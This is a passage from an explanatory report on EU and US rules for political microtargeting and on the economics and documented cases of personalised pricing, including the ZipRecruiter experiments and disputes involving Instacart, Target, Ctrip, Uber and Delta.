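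The EU's law on online political advertising led two of the largest sellers, Google and Meta, to leave the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the law took effect, saying the definition was too broad for it to identify the covered advertisements reliably. Meta followed in July 2025, citing operational burdens and legal uncertainty. Their withdrawal removed a major source of targeted messages to voters, along with a cheap way for small parties and charities to reach people who do not already follow them. Politicians can still publish unpaid posts, and the platforms still use personal data to decide who sees them.

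### Platforms, shops and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They also may not show anyone political or commercial advertisements based on profiling with the GDPR's special categories of data. The largest platforms must publish a searchable archive of their advertisements. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its archive was inadequate.

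An early dispute concerned proxies, which are non-sensitive facts that reveal sensitive ones. LinkedIn let advertisers target users by the professional groups they had joined. Campaigners complained that membership of some groups could reveal a person's religion, politics or sexual orientation. In June 2024, after the Commission asked LinkedIn about the feature, the company switched it off for users in the EU.

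The DSA does not cover a shop that profiles visitors to its own website. The Commission wants to close this gap with the Digital Fairness Act, which it proposed on 11 November 2026. Article 12 of the proposal would extend the two restrictions on profiling to traders in general, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Another article would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal. If they adopt it, it would apply 12 months after entering into force. It covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not affect election campaigns.

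The proposal omits the rule most relevant to individual-level models, a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured this ban, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 does not contain it. The proposal does let authorities assess a practice from the viewpoint of someone in a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, and that tiredness, loneliness or distress can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. An evening of low mood might not be grave enough to meet the proposed test, even though a company could detect it and profit from it. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("a missed opportunity"), complains more broadly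 that the proposal leaves consumers unprotected against online tracking and the trade in their data.

### Free speech in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's limits on political targeting, and the First Amendment would make one hard to defend in court. The amendment protects political speech more strongly than commercial advertising. Courts uphold a law that restricts political messages because of their content only if the law serves a compelling public interest and goes no further than necessary.

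A law that restricts the use of data rather than the message may still conflict with the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. The Court held that the law burdened speech because it singled out marketers and let others use the same records. A ban on voter profiles that applied only to political campaigns would invite the same objection. However, the Court suggested that a broader privacy law with few exceptions might survive.

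Disclosure rules have a better chance of surviving in court. *Citizens United* (2010) freed companies to spend money on elections but upheld requirements to say who paid for an advertisement. In 2019, however, a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political advertisements on their websites.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct in commerce, but it has no general power over campaign messages. State privacy laws typically give residents a right to opt out of targeted advertising by businesses, but most political campaigns are not businesses. Texas comes closest to the AI Act's bans with a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, whereas the EU's bans don't require proof of intent.

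### Penalties after Cambridge Analytica

| Year | Who acted | Against whom | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ICO (UK) | Facebook | £500,000 fine | Failing to protect users' data from apps |
| 2019 | UK court, in a case brought by the ICO | SCL Elections | £15,000 fine | Ignoring an order to give an American academic the data it held on him |
| 2019 | FTC | Facebook | $5 billion penalty | Breaking a 2012 privacy order |
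| 2019 | US Securities and Exchange Commission | Facebook | $100 million penalty | Telling investors that misuse of data was only a possibility when it had already happened |
| 2019 | FTC | Cambridge Analytica | Order to delete data, no fine | Deceiving app users |
| 2020 | UK Insolvency Service | Alexander Nix | Seven-year ban from running companies | Letting SCL companies offer unethical services, such as entrapment |

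The ICO fined Facebook the most that British law allowed at the time, which was about six minutes of the company's revenue that year. Facebook later paid the fine without admitting liability. The FTC's penalty was thousands of times larger, but it also covered privacy failures unrelated to Cambridge Analytica.

The FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica may be the more useful precedent for models that predict individual choices, although the company was already bankrupt. The order required it to delete the Facebook data and any algorithms or equations derived from them. Deleting only the data would have achieved little, because a trained model can keep scoring voters without the records used to build it.

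European institutions have broken the rules too. In 2023 the European Commission ran advertisements on X to promote a proposed law on detecting child sexual abuse material. It used keywords to exclude people interested in, among others, the politicians Marine Le Pen and Giorgia Meloni. After a complaint from the privacy group noyb, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found in December 2024 that the Commission had unlawfully processed data about people's political opinions. The keywords revealed enough about people's politics to make the targeting unlawful. The Supervisor issued a reprimand but no fine, because the campaign had ended.

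### Do notices protect people?

Labels and notices are supposed to help voters recognise a targeted advertisement and judge it more critically. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella et al., 2025) tested this with political advertisements that matched or did not match the reader's personality. Some participants also saw a warning that the advertisement was targeted at them. The matching advertisements remained more persuasive even with the warning. The result shows that a warning is a poor remedy for the effect of targeting, but not that the effect is large, since the team's earlier experiments found only a modest advantage.

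Training can help people notice targeting. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2021) reports two online experiments with 828 people. Some participants filled in a short questionnaire about one of their own traits, such as extraversion, and then judged which advertisements were aimed at people like them. The questionnaire improved their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points, even without feedback on their answers. Merely reading a description of the trait did not help.

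But the experiments measured whether people could spot the advertisements, not whether they could resist them. Carrella and colleagues warned participants about the targeting, and it still worked. Better detection may therefore do little to reduce the effect of targeting. People would also need to know which trait an advertiser was using, and a model that combines hundreds of weak signals may not use any trait they could name.

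A public archive of political ads lets journalists and rival parties see and answer promises that a party showed to only some voters, even if no voter reads the labels on the ads. The archive's value depends on platforms filling it in properly, and on enough political advertising remaining on those platforms to make it worth searching.

### A campaign aimed at anxious voters

Suppose a political party in an EU country wants to show a frightening advertisement about burglary to voters who a model predicts are anxious. The model uses late-night phone activity, shopping and reading habits, but no medical records or data on anyone's religion, ethnicity or politics.

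The first obstacle is the regulation on political advertising, which makes the targeting illegal if the party bought the data from a broker, whatever the model predicts. To comply, the party would have to collect the data directly from voters, perhaps through its own app, and get their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. Few people are likely to agree, and those who do may already support the party.

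Even with consent, the anxiety score may itself be sensitive data. The GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a protected fact only indirectly. In that case, the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A score that predicts an anxiety disorder would probably count as health data, which would make the targeting illegal. A score for a tendency to worry is less clear, because everyone has some degree of it and it doesn't necessarily reveal anything about a person's health. The party would presumably claim that its model predicts only a tendency to worry, and a regulator could reply that the same people would score highly on both. The DSA's ban on advertisements based on sensitive data would raise the same question on a social network.

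The AI Act's bans are less likely to stop the party. An anxiety disorder might count as a disability under Article 5(1)(b), but ordinary worry is similar to loneliness, which the European Commission excludes. Article 5(1)(a) fits better, since the campaign secretly exploits a psychological weakness. But the authorities would have to show that the advertisement substantially impaired voters' decisions, and the experiments so far suggest that tailoring usually has a small effect. They would also have to show significant harm. The Commission mentions physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a changed vote is not obviously any of these. The case would be stronger if the advertisement caused serious distress or incited violence against a minority.

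In the United States the campaign would probably be legal, unless the party or its supplier had obtained the data by deception or by breaking a privacy law.

The party could also avoid predicting anxiety by testing the burglary advertisement on a random sample of consenting voters and training an uplift model to find people likely to respond as the most receptive ones did. The model might select mostly the same anxious voters without producing an anxiety score. A regulator would then find it much harder to prove that the party had used health data, and the consent requirement would be the main protection left.

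## How a personalised price is set and who gains from it

Unlike a political campaign, which never sees how a person votes, a shop sees at once whether a customer accepts its price. It can therefore test prices, fit a choice model to the results and work out which price earns the most from each customer. Some customers then pay more and others less. In the best field experiment so far, a majority would have paid less than under the most profitable single price, but customers as a group would still have been worse off.

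### Dynamic, group, randomised and personalised prices

Two people can see different prices for the same thing without the seller knowing anything about either of them.

| Kind of price | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Demand, stock or competitors' prices at that moment | An air fare that rises as the plane fills up |
| Group | Membership of a broad class | A student ticket |
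| Randomised | Chance | A web shop testing two prices |
| Personalised | Data about the buyer | A discount calculated from someone's purchase history |

*When Pricing Gets Personal* (Hamilton, Collins and Olsen, 2026) uses "algorithmic pricing" for any price set with the help of software. A seller can use software for all four kinds of pricing, so a customer can't tell from the term alone whether the seller used personal data.

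Group pricing becomes more like personalised pricing as the groups get smaller. *The Price is Right* (Spivack, 2026), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of new parents who earn over $80,000 and buy groceries online at least once a month. Economists call group pricing third-degree price discrimination. In first-degree price discrimination, a seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. Personalised pricing is usually still third-degree, because two customers with identical records get the same price, but the groups can be very small, since thirty yes-or-no facts can distinguish more than a billion types of customer.

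Sellers can also personalise in ways that are hard to see. They can show some customers more expensive products first, which changes what people pay without changing any price. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, note that sellers often send personal prices as discounts by email or app to avoid a backlash. They also mention "sticky targeting", in which the seller briefly changes the price for everyone when a particular customer arrives, so that it looks like dynamic pricing to other visitors.

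### From a choice model to a price

Let P(p) be the probability that a customer buys at price p, and c the cost of supplying one more unit. The seller wants the price that maximises expected profit from that customer:

(p − c) P(p)

A slightly higher price earns more if the customer buys, but makes a sale less likely. At the best price, the two effects cancel out:

P + (p − c) P′(p) = 0

In the logit model, raising the price by a small amount lowers P at a rate of bP(1 − P) per franc, where b is the customer's price sensitivity. Substituting this for −P′ gives the pricing rule:

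p − c = 1 / (b(1 − P))

Since P depends on the price, a computer has to search for the price at which both sides of the equation are equal. Other things being equal, a customer who is half as sensitive to price gets a higher price.

Suppose a company sells a downloadable game that costs nothing to copy, so c = 0. Not buying has a score of zero, and buying has a score of V = 3 − bp. The price sensitivity b is 0.2 for buyer A and 0.4 for buyer B. The last two rows of the table show expected consumer surplus, the value in francs that each buyer can expect beyond what they pay. In the logit model it equals (1/b) ln(1 + e^V).

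| | One price | Personal prices | Discount for B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for A | 8.90 | 12.79 | 8.90 |
| Price for B | 8.90 | 6.39 | 6.39 |
| Chance that A buys | 77% | 61% | 77% |
| Chance that B buys | 36% | 61% | 61% |
| Seller's expected profit | 10.11 | 11.68 | 10.76 |
| A's expected surplus | 7.39 | 4.69 | 7.39 |
| B's expected surplus | 1.13 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Personal prices raise the seller's profit by 1.57 francs and lower the two buyers' combined surplus by 1.48. B gains, but A loses more than twice as much. The total gain is only about 0.09 francs, so in this example personal prices mainly move money from A to the seller and B.

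The company could charge these personal prices without ever showing A an unusual one. It could set a list price of 12.79 and send B a half-price coupon. A would then pay the same list price as anybody else, and B would feel lucky. If the company instead gave B a discount from the old price of 8.90, B and the seller would both gain and A would lose nothing. But once the company can send B a coupon, it can raise the list price without worrying about losing B. Spivack's recommendation that discounts should relate to real baseline prices is therefore important but hard to enforce, because a price that a shop actually charges some people can still be higher than the one it would have charged everybody.

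A is not necessarily richer than B. The model shows only that A keeps buying as the price goes up, which might be because A has no car and only one shop within reach, or needs a new boiler today. A lack of alternatives can also raise the score itself, because V compares buying with not buying. If B's score started at 4 instead of 3, B's personal price would rise from 6.39 to 8.02, even though B would be just as sensitive to price as before. Hamilton and colleagues warn that personalised pricing can be regressive for this reason, because people with few other options may pay the most.

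### The ZipRecruiter experiments

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, worked with ZipRecruiter to test personalised pricing on real customers. ZipRecruiter is a website where employers pay a monthly subscription to advertise jobs and receive CVs. In 2015 it charged small employers $99 a month.

In the first experiment, each of 7,867 employers who reached the payment page saw one of ten randomly assigned prices between $19 and $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 cut the share who subscribed by only a quarter, so ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little to maximise its profit. Dubé and Misra then fitted a logit model in which an employer's baseline tendency to subscribe and its sensitivity to price both depended on its registration answers, such as its state, the type of job and whether the job came with health insurance. They coded these answers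 as 133 yes-or-no variables and used the lasso, a statistical method that drops variables that add little. They repeated the fit 100 times with different weights on the data to see how uncertain the results were.

According to the model, the best single price was $327, which would raise revenue per visitor by 55%. Personal prices would raise it by a further 19%. They ranged from $126 to $6,292, and the highest were far above any price the experiment had tested. ZipRecruiter's managers did not want to charge more than $499, partly because they feared ill will. With that cap, the further gain fell to 8%.

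In the second experiment, about a quarter of a new group of small employers saw $99, a quarter saw $249 and the rest saw personal prices of up to $499. Average revenue per visitor was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. Most of the increase came from charging everybody more. Personal prices earned 10% more than the flat $249, close to what the model had predicted, but the difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.069).

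The model predicted individual employers' choices poorly. It correctly predicted whether an employer would subscribe for 76.9% of the employers not used to fit it, but only about 23% of employers subscribed in the first experiment, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been about as accurate. A seller can still profit from such a model, because setting prices requires only accurate predictions of how similar customers respond on average. Personalised pricing may therefore be profitable even when a model does poorly in tests of individual prediction, as digital twins have.

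### Who would have gained at ZipRecruiter

The experiments measured revenue directly, but Dubé and Misra had to calculate consumer surplus from the model. The answer depends heavily on which prices they compare:

| Comparison | Employers' total surplus | ZipRecruiter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Personal prices without a cap, against $327 for all | −25% | +19% |
| Personal prices up to $499, against $327 for all | −2% | +8% |
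| Personal prices up to $499, against $249 for all | −11% | +10% |

The most quoted result, that over 60% of customers would benefit, means that 63% of employers would have got an uncapped personal price below $327. The technology industry group CCIA describes them as "individual consumers", though they were businesses. ZipRecruiter never charged $327, and every uncapped personal price was higher than the $99 it had previously charged. Dubé and Misra chose $327 for the comparison because a company would normally find its best single price eventually. That comparison is reasonable for judging personalisation on its own, but ZipRecruiter settled on $249 and was still charging that in 2021.

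Adding up everyone's surplus gives a dollar the same weight whether it goes to a large employer or a small one. Dubé and Misra also tried averages that give more weight to customers who get little from the service. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies people's surpluses together instead of adding them. For A and B it rises from 2.89 to 3.32 under personal prices, while the ordinary average falls from 4.26 to 3.52. For ZipRecruiter's customers, uncapped personal prices lowered the ordinary average by 25% but raised the geometric mean by 1%. An average that gives even more weight to customers with little surplus rose by 39%.

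These averages measure inequality in what people gain from one product, which need not match inequality in income. A poor person who badly needs something can have a large surplus to lose. At ZipRecruiter the two kinds of inequality roughly matched, since small companies hiring part-time staff tended to get lower prices and larger ones offering generous benefits tended to pay more. We can't assume the same pattern for groceries or medicines.

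Dubé and Misra also simulated laws that would let the company use only some of its data. They divided the data into six kinds and tried 62 combinations, all of which left employers between 13% and about 30% worse off in total than a single price of $327. But using more data did not always increase the loss. Employers had almost $1 less surplus each when the company could use only the job's benefits than when it could also use the type of company and the number of vacancies. Banning some inputs could therefore backfire, although letting the company use the state or the type of job did hurt employers.

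### What browsing histories add

ZipRecruiter's customers described themselves on a form. Most online shops know less about a new visitor, but they may be able to get a browsing history. Shiller (2020) estimated how using such histories to set prices would have affected Netflix's profits in 2006, when it rented out DVDs by post. Setting prices by demographics alone would have raised profits by 0.25%, and adding browsing histories would have raised them by 12.99%.

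According to an earlier draft, *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016), the data covered 61,312 computer users and their visits to 4,788 websites. Visits to Amazon and Wikipedia, for example, were reasons to charge a user more. The estimated profit gain was slightly higher in the draft than in the later version. In the draft's estimates, with personalised prices, some people would have paid nearly twice as much as others, and total consumer surplus would have fallen by 1.79%.

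These figures are less reliable than ZipRecruiter's. Netflix charged everybody the same prices, so Shiller could not observe how people responded to different prices. He used people's browsing to predict who subscribed, then estimated price sensitivity by assuming that Netflix had already set its prices to maximise profit. That assumption would have been badly wrong for ZipRecruiter, which charged less than a third of its most profitable single price. He also had to guess who most of the subscribers were from the number of pages they viewed on Netflix's site.

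Supermarkets can estimate a shopper's price sensitivity for one product from their purchases of others. The model in *Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories* (2019) combines a shopper's behaviour across categories to estimate how they would respond to the price of a product they have rarely or never bought. On held-out data, it identified the most price-sensitive shoppers, and in simulations this made targeted discounts considerably more valuable. Shiller (2022) reports that several studies found potential profit gains of around 10% to 50%. Most of these estimates come from simulations, so the ZipRecruiter trial deserves more weight than the top of that range.

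### Almost any division of the gains is possible

More data always lets a monopolist earn at least as much as before, because it can ignore the data and charge everyone the same. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved that theory says very little else about who gains. They identified three limits:

- consumer surplus cannot fall below zero, since nobody has to buy
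- profit cannot fall below what the best single price would earn
- profit and consumer surplus together cannot exceed the total value of the product to buyers, minus the cost of making it

Any combination of profit and consumer surplus within these limits can occur if the seller's data sort buyers into the right groups. On a graph of one against the other, the possible combinations form a triangle.

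A small example shows how data could help buyers. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and 420 people want one each. Seventy of them value it at $1, seventy at $2, and so on up to $6. One of the best single prices is $4. At that price 210 people buy, the seller earns $840 and the buyers' surplus is $210. Now suppose the seller's data put people into three groups, following a method that Bergemann and colleagues describe:

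| Who is in the group | Price | Revenue | Revenue if the price were $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 people who value it at $1, and 10 at each value from $2 to $6 | $1 | $120 | $120 |
| 60 people who value it at $2, and 30 at each value from $3 to $6 | $2 | $360 | $360 |
| 30 people at each value from $3 to $6 | $3 | $360 | $360 |

The seller loses nothing by charging each group the lower price instead of $4. Everyone buys, profit is still $840, and consumer surplus triples to $630. The method works by mixing just enough people with low valuations into each group to make a low price worthwhile. If the data revealed each person's exact valuation, the seller would take the whole $1,470 and leave buyers no surplus.

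A seller choosing its own data has no reason to create the groups in the table. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company might create them if it considered consumers' interests when releasing data to sellers, perhaps under pressure from a regulator. Even then, some people who value the product at $6 would pay $1 and others $3, so buyers would have a reason to lie about themselves. The full range of outcomes may also be impossible when a seller has several products. *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination* (Haghpanah and Siegel, 2021) shows that buyers are guaranteed the possibility of gaining all the extra value only when the seller does best by offering just its best product.

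In theory, personalised pricing can have almost any effect on consumers, so the evidence has to come from particular markets. At ZipRecruiter, none of the 62 combinations of data raised total consumer surplus. Outsiders usually see only prices and sales, but even these can limit how much consumer surplus could have changed. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) compares a period when everybody paid the same price with a later one when prices varied. It shows how to calculate the range of changes in consumer surplus that are consistent with the data, assuming the seller maximises revenue.

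### Access, lost surplus and trust

Supporters of personalised pricing argue that it lets people buy things they could not otherwise afford. With a personalised price, for example, B's chance of buying the game rises from 36% to 61%. CCIA adds that price-sensitive customers often have low incomes. It also argues that sellers with imperfect data tend to give discounts to people they might lose, rather than charge everyone the maximum.

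This benefit is real, but it does not always occur. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that price discrimination raises total welfare only if it greatly increases sales by reaching people the seller did not serve before. At ZipRecruiter, the model predicted that 12% of visitors would subscribe at $327 and that 12% would also subscribe at uncapped personal prices, so new customers would only replace others who had been priced out. A student or low-income discount can also reach poorer buyers, and the seller needs to know only one fact about them.

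The main objection is that the seller takes surplus that buyers would have kept. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius think buyers generally lose more as prices become more personal. An economist might answer that a transfer from buyers to shareholders isn't a loss to society, and that higher profits encourage companies to develop new products. Shiller's draft makes the same point about innovation, but notes that higher profits also encourage companies to merge. The economist would also be assuming that what people are willing to pay reflects what a product is worth to them. Someone who overestimates how often they will go to the gym may accept a price that leaves them worse off, and a seller that can spot such people can charge them more.

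Personalised prices can also damage trust. If people think prices are unfair, they may stop buying or spend time looking for a better deal. Dubé and Misra acknowledge that their experiments could not measure a backlash that builds up over years. Companies can point to ZipRecruiter's cap as evidence that they have good reason to avoid a backlash, but they can also avoid one by hiding from customers that others are charged different prices.

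Finally, buyers may waste effort disguising themselves as people who would pay less. Dubé and Misra think few employers would manage this at ZipRecruiter, because false answers would bring them worse candidates and they could not easily work out which answers lowered the price. Shiller similarly argues that few people would change thousands of browsing habits to save money on one subscription. This means less effort is wasted, but customers can also do little to protect themselves.

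### When buyers can go elsewhere

ZipRecruiter's managers did not expect rivals to react to higher prices, so Dubé and Misra treated the company as a monopolist. Competition can reverse the result. Rhodes and Zhou explain this with a classic 1988 model by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives. Two shops stand at opposite ends of a street one kilometre long, and customers live evenly spread along it. Customers dislike walking a kilometre as much as paying one franc, and the product costs nothing to make. If each shop has to charge everyone the same price, both charge one franc.

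With personal prices, the shops compete for each customer separately. To win a customer who lives a quarter of the way along, the far shop will cut its price to zero. The near shop can then charge at most half a franc, which is what the shorter walk is worth to that customer. Only people living right beside a shop still pay a full franc. The average price falls to half a franc, and the shops' profits fall by half. Each shop would like to be able to charge its loyal customers more, but both lose when both can do it.

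If more people live near the middle of the street, the shops compete harder even with a single price, which falls below one franc. People near the ends then pay more under personal prices than under the single price. In real markets, these are the people who strongly prefer one brand. Rhodes and Zhou prove that customers as a group still gain under fairly general conditions, provided everybody buys from someone.

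Personalised pricing can instead harm customers when many people buy nothing. When costs are high, some customers value only one company's product at more than it costs to make. Rivals can't profitably win these customers, so that company can charge them the most they would pay. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, personalised pricing therefore tends to help customers when costs are low or there are many companies, and to harm them when few people buy. CCIA's argument that rivals' discounts push prices down applies to the first kind of market. Rhodes and Zhou also assume that companies know exactly what each customer would pay, but no published predictive model comes close to that accuracy.

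Customers can be worse off when only some companies have the data than when every company personalises its prices or none does, so making a data-rich seller share its data with rivals may protect them as well as a ban would. In the long run, personalised pricing also affects how many companies enter a market. Rhodes and Zhou find that when companies can enter freely, it leads to the number of companies that is best for society, and customers gain. This is little help to customers of a company that new rivals cannot easily challenge.

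## Personalised pricing cases on record

ZipRecruiter let two economists publish the results of its experiments with personalised prices. Few companies allow this, so most of what the public knows about the practice comes from shoppers, journalists and regulators. They can often show that two people saw different prices. Showing that personal data caused the difference is harder, and showing that the seller had estimated what each person would pay is harder still. The table shows what the evidence establishes in the main cases.

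| Case | Did prices differ? | Did data about the buyer cause it? | Did the seller estimate what that buyer would pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZipRecruiter, 2015 | Yes | Yes, registration answers | Yes, from how similar customers responded |
| Target's app, 2019 | Yes, by $100 on one television | Yes, location | No evidence |
| Hotel booking sites, 2025 | Yes, over $800 against $318 | Probably, location | No evidence |
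| Kroger's coupons | Yes, through discounts | Yes, purchase history | Unclear |
| Instacart, 2025 | Yes, by up to 23% | No sign of it | No evidence |
| Ctrip, 2020 | Yes, 2,889 yuan against 1,378 | Not established | No evidence |
| Uber and phone batteries, 2023 | Yes, by 6% in one comparison | Not established | Uber studied the link but denies using it |
| Delta and Fetcherr, 2025 | Not established | Delta denies it | Delta denies it |
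| JetBlue, 2026 | One fare rose by $230 in a day | Alleged in court, denied | Alleged in court, denied |

### Instacart's price tests

In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative tested prices on Instacart, an American platform for ordering groceries from local shops, with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news outlet More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at Safeway and Target stores. In each test, volunteers chose the same store, added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time, and sent in screenshots. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in usable records.

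Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. The largest gaps were about 23%. For example, a box of corn flakes cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69 at the same Safeway in Washington. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost between $114.34 and $123.93. Some differences affected only the apparent discount. Everyone in Seattle saw a price of $3.99 for one brand of crackers, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69.

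Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or roughly 7% of the family's grocery bill. In the basket prices it reports for the five stores, the gap between the cheapest and most expensive basket was 4% to 8%. The $1,200 is therefore the difference between always paying the highest prices and always paying the lowest, not the cost of the tests to a typical family.

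The researchers also checked whether Instacart had used shoppers' data to decide which prices they saw. They compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, for some of the tests, how often people used the platform, and found only small differences that could be due to chance. Instacart said it had assigned customers to test groups at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. Random assignment is therefore the most likely explanation. The check was fairly weak, though, because each test had fewer than 40 usable records on average and the researchers lacked the detailed purchase histories that Instacart holds.

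In slides published by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, Consumer Reports contrasts Instacart's account with patents held by the company and its pricing subsidiary, Eversight. The patents mention grouping customers by purchase history, age and income. Instacart said that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". The patents show that the companies considered these methods, but not that they used them in these tests.

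Testing random prices can be the first step towards personalised ones, as it was at ZipRecruiter, because the seller learns how different customers respond. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that its pricing tools helped to find out which product categories customers are more price-sensitive about. Those estimates are for categories such as cereal or eggs, not individual customers, but combining the same test results with a customer's purchase history could help to estimate that person's sensitivity too.

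The findings came out on 9 December 2025, and Reuters soon reported that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing technology. On 22 December the company ended the tests, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Chain Store Age reports that customers buying the same items at the same store at the same time should now always see the same prices. In January 2026 New York's Attorney General asked Instacart for details of its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. Instacart also agreed to refund customers $60 million in an FTC settlement in December 2025, but that case concerned delivery fees and free trials.

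Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts. It had told the researchers that brands may use behavioural data to decide who gets a discount, so personal data can still affect what someone pays.

### Prices that depend on where the buyer is

In 2019, KARE 11, a Minneapolis television station, found that the price of a Samsung television in Target's app rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when a reporter arrived at a store. Prosecutors in several California counties later sued Target, alleging that its app changed prices depending on whether a customer was inside or outside a store, which the Alameda County District Attorney calls "geo-fencing". They also accused Target of charging more at the checkout than its lowest advertised price.

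Target agreed to pay $5 million in civil penalties, according to the Ventura County District Attorney's *Target Corporation to Pay $5 Million in Price Accuracy Settlement* (2022). AP's *Target Corp. Pays $5 Million to Settle Pricing Lawsuit* reports that the settlement also bars Target from using the technology to raise prices. The two sides agreed on the judgment, so no court ruled on the evidence.

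Mouse Print, a consumer blog, points out that the lower "parking lot price" was the price on Target's website, which anyone could see at home. The app switched to the shop's own price when the customer got close. Target therefore used data about customers only to tell whether they were near a shop. That could still be profitable, since people who have already driven to a shop are less likely to go elsewhere.

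Hotel booking sites have shown much larger differences. In *Your Data, Their Profit*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Owens (2026) cites a test by the San Francisco news site SFGATE. A New York room cost over $800 a night for someone browsing from San Francisco and $318 for someone browsing from Kansas City, on the same dates. Owens runs Groundwork Collaborative and wants Congress to ban the practice. The sites could estimate each visitor's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. But a price for all of San Francisco's roughly 800,000 residents is a group price rather than an individual one. The booking company may have charged them more because it assumed they were rich, or the hotel may have been running a promotion elsewhere.

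In 2012, *The Wall Street Journal* simulated visits to the website of Staples, an office supplier, from all over the United States. The same stapler cost $15.79 in some places and $14.29 in others. The best predictor of the price was whether a rival had a shop within about 20 miles. Staples seems to have charged more where customers had fewer alternatives, as a seller following the logit pricing rule would.

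The travel site Orbitz used data about visitors to choose which hotels to show them. According to Owens, the site found that Mac users spent more on hotels and then showed them different, often more expensive options.

### Phone batteries and loyal customers

Owens also repeats an allegation that Uber charges more when a rider's phone is almost out of battery. The claim goes back to a 2016 interview on the NPR podcast *Hidden Brain* with Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research. Chen said that people with a low battery were more willing to accept surge pricing, the higher fares that Uber charges when demand is high. Uber could tell when a battery was low because its app switches to a power-saving mode. But Chen also said that the company did not use this information to set fares.

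In 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Dernière Heure* tried to test the claim by requesting the same Uber trip in Brussels on two phones. The fare was €16.60 on the phone with 84% battery and €17.56 on the one with 12%. Uber again denied using battery levels. A single comparison proves very little, because fares change from minute to minute and the phones may have differed in other ways. Repeating the comparison dozens of times and swapping which phone had the higher charge would have been a much better test.

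Many people in China suspect companies of overcharging their most loyal customers, a practice known as *shashu*, or "killing the familiar". The best-known court case began in July 2020, when a customer named Hu booked a hotel room for 2,889 yuan through Ctrip, a large travel platform. She expected a discount as a top-tier member, but at the hotel she learned that the room's listed price was 1,377.63 yuan. In 2021, a court in Shaoxing ordered Ctrip to pay her 4,777.48 yuan, including three times the difference between the two prices.

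The court based Hu's award on Ctrip's misleading conduct and its failure to supervise what sellers charged. Hu did not have to prove that a new customer would have paid less, or that an algorithm had used her purchase history. Ctrip blamed an outside supplier for the price. News reports still often present the case as proof that Ctrip used data to exploit a loyal customer.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai came closer to testing for personalisation by taking more than 800 taxi and ride-hailing trips in five Chinese cities. They reported that iPhone users received an average discount of 2.07 yuan, compared with 4.12 yuan for other users. Phone type is data about the passenger and a plausible sign of income. But these averages cover many journeys, so differences between the trips may explain part of the gap.

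### What Delta and Kroger deny

The dispute over Delta Air Lines began with statements by its president, Glen Hauenstein. At an investor event in November 2024, he described a future in which AI would offer a price "on that flight, on that time, to you, the individual". In July 2025 he said that Delta was using software from the Israeli company Fetcherr to help set 3% of its domestic fares and aimed to reach 20% by the end of the year.

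Three senators asked whether Delta planned to charge each passenger the most that person would pay. Delta replied that Fetcherr's software uses aggregated data to forecast demand for flights and recommends fares to Delta's analysts. Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*, reports that Delta repeated its denial in October 2026. Delta said it had never used, tested or planned a fare that "targets customers with individualized offers based on personal data".

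If Delta's account is right, the software does dynamic pricing, which airlines have practised for decades. Hauenstein's remark suggests that at least one senior manager had more personalised pricing in mind, but it does not show that two passengers ever saw different fares for the same seat at the same time.

In 2024 members of Congress asked whether electronic shelf labels would let the supermarket chain Kroger raise prices at busy times, and whether it would use facial recognition to tailor prices to shoppers. Kroger said it had never used surge pricing and that its label tests were meant to lower prices. That answer concerns dynamic pricing, which is easy to confuse with the targeted discounts in Kroger's loyalty scheme. The company uses scheme members' purchase histories to decide which coupons to send them.

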